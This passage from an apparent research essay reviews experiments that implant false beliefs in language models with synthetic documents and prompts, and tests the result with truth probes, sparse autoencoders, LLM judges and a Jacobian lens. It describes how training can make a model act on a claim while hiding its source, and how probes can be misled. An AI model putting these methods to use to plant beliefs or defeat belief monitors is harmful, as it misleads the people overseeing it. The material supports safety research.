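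The model more plausibly accepted the claim in Bratman's sense. Like the cook who leaves out the nuts, a model that wants its flaws to go unnoticed loses little by adding a comment that might help. The same thing happened when Wang and colleagues only put the claim in the system prompt.

### What the probes detected

Slocum and colleagues fitted an ordinary truth probe to the activations of Llama 3.3 70B, using right and wrong answers to 200 general-knowledge questions. They turned each question about an implanted claim into two statements. For cakes, one would give the baking temperature as 350°F and the other as 450°F. An implanting method succeeded if the probe marked the false statement as true and the true one as false. Both documents and prompting achieved this for most claims, but not for the egregious ones. Wang and colleagues got similar results with a probe fitted to correct and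 incorrect translations between English and Spanish.

These mistakes are evidence that the probe does not track only what is true in the world, because training the model on a falsehood changed the probe's output to match what the model had learned. According to the study's own summary, a high error rate suggests that the model genuinely believes the claims. But the prompted model's activations also marked the claim as true, and it still dropped the claim under pressure, which makes that interpretation harder to accept. The probe may detect what the model treats as true in the current conversation, which can differ from what it would continue to treat as true.

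To make the test stricter, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in one copy of Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 subjects it had not been trained on. They fitted a probe to tell true from false statements in 59 of the 60 subjects, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each subject. The implanted true claims stop the probe from succeeding just by recognising recent training. The probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but it failed on all those about events after the training data ends and on three of the five about earlier events. No single direction separated the most plausible falsehoods from the truth.

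A probe can also distinguish the less plausible claims for reasons unrelated to disbelief. The researchers examined a similar probe with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into features that people can often interpret. Some features were active on false statements, but others were active on hypothetical scenarios or on typical, unsurprising text. The synthetic documents contained far more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages did, so the probe was probably also detecting the documents' style.

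Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, show that training on a narrow subject leaves a strong bias in the activations, which simple tools can use to identify the subject. Slocum and colleagues also saw this in their models' answers. When asked whether they had any surprising beliefs, the models often named the implanted claim. This shows that the claim is unusually prominent, not that the model doubts it, since someone who had just read 40,000 articles about cakes might mention cakes too.

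### Scoring the answers

Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each reply agreed more with the false claim or the true one. The researchers left out refusals and replies that it rated ambiguous. When asked open questions about events after the training data ends, the trained model declined to answer about 20 per cent of the time and the untrained model about 50 per cent, usually because the event was too recent for the model to know about.

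Excluding ambiguous replies can make a score look more decisive than the behaviour behind it. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, and the judge finds 45 replies in line with the false claim, 15 in line with the truth and 40 ambiguous. The score is 45 ÷ 60, or 75 per cent, although fewer than half of the replies reflect the claim. A model that only half holds a claim might well hedge, and the score leaves those replies out. Publishing the share of ambiguous replies next to each score would help.

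High scores on recent events also need to be compared with the model's scores before training. Slocum and colleagues chose newsworthy true events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and these tended to be surprising. The false versions, in which the event had not happened, were therefore more plausible, and the model often agreed with them before any training.

### Newer models

Slocum and colleagues repeated the experiment on models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and the larger ones held the claims at least as firmly as the smaller ones. The GPT-4.1 models, the most capable they tried, held them most firmly. These 2025 results are encouraging for the method, but stronger models may be better at noticing that something is wrong with what they have learned.

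Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, used many of the same tests on Qwen3-8B. They wanted the model to believe any claim a researcher placed in a special field of its prompt. They trained it on documents about thousands of false claims, each document preceded by the matching claim in that field, and then tested it on claims not used in training. They counted a reply as belief only if the model acted on the claim without mentioning the field in its reply or chain of thought. On simple questions, the model did so 9 per cent of the time before this training, 65 per cent after training on 100 claims, and 86 per cent after training on 10,000.

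When the questions assumed the true facts or the user pushed back, the new model held its claims less firmly than models that Sutradhar and Roger had trained on one claim each. This matches the earlier finding that prompted claims are more fragile. The claims came from the same generator as the training claims, so they may have been easier than unrelated ones.

Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for acting on the claim without saying where it came from. Its scores rose again and on some tests matched those of the models trained on a single claim. But the researchers warn that these scores are harder to trust because the reward was almost the same as the measure. A model trained not to mention the source of a claim may seem to believe it more deeply than it does.

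They therefore used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle layers into the words they make the model more likely to produce. They measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared while the model answered. These words appeared clearly when the original model was given a false claim in the prompt, but hardly at all in the trained models. Models trained on one false claim still showed the words for other false claims but not for their own, so the training had not removed them everywhere. However, the absence of doubt is weaker evidence than the presence of belief, because the words might also be missing in a model absorbed in a story.

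### Matching the model's other claims

A researcher may find that a model treats the cake claim just as it treats the boiling point of water. This shows that the implanted claim matches the model's ordinary ones, but it leaves open whether the ordinary ones are beliefs. A false entry written in an online encyclopedia's house style would match the other entries, but the encyclopedia would not believe any of them. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that checking whether a model believes an implanted claim takes essentially the same methods as checking any other claim, so implanting one does not avoid the original problem.

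The comparison is unfair in one respect, because the cake claim guides what the model does, unlike the entry in the encyclopedia. The results on use, integration and persistence are therefore evidence of belief whether or not the model's other claims are beliefs. The probe results, however, depend on the comparison, because the probe was trained to tell true from false on the model's ordinary claims.

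Models also hold some ordinary claims, such as the capital of France, more firmly than others, such as the result of a minor golf negotiation. Under enough pressure, some models have even given up the claim that the Earth is round. Matching the weakest of these claims is an easy test for an implanted falsehood. A fairer test would compare each falsehood with a true claim that is about equally obscure and that the model learned in the same way. Wang and colleagues did something like this with true news from after the training data ended. Models learned the news about as well from synthetic documents as from real articles, which suggests that training on synthetic documents is not very unusual.

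In a further experiment, Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every training document saying that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The notice weakened the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the others, although the same models easily recognised the documents as false when asked. A person who read such a notice 40,000 times would be unlikely to believe the documents. The claims failed to take hold only when the training used chats in which the model was instructed to pretend. A defender of model beliefs could reply that the claims still guide what the models do afterwards, however the models should have responded to the notice. But if beliefs have to form in response to evidence, these claims formed in the wrong way, and models may learn some things in pre-training in the same way.

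A claim can also come to resemble the truth because training has weakened the model's ability to distinguish true from false. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether things were real or fictional, including invented places such as the Ondari River. Models trained on a single false claim lost much of their ability to tell the two apart, while the model trained on thousands of claims with a special field in the prompt kept most of it. The experiment with small Llama models had a similar result. Before training, the probe's average probability in the larger model was 0.88 higher for plain truths than for plain falsehoods. After training on one of three false claims, the gap shrank to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on ordinary dialogue left the gap unchanged, but training on mathematics problems reduced it to 0.75, so unfamiliar text may cause part of the effect.

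A researcher who finds that a model treats the claim about baking cakes at 450°F as true should therefore also ask it about the Ondari River. If the model now accepts the claim about the river too, the cake claim may resemble the model's ordinary knowledge only because the model has become worse at recognising falsehoods in general.
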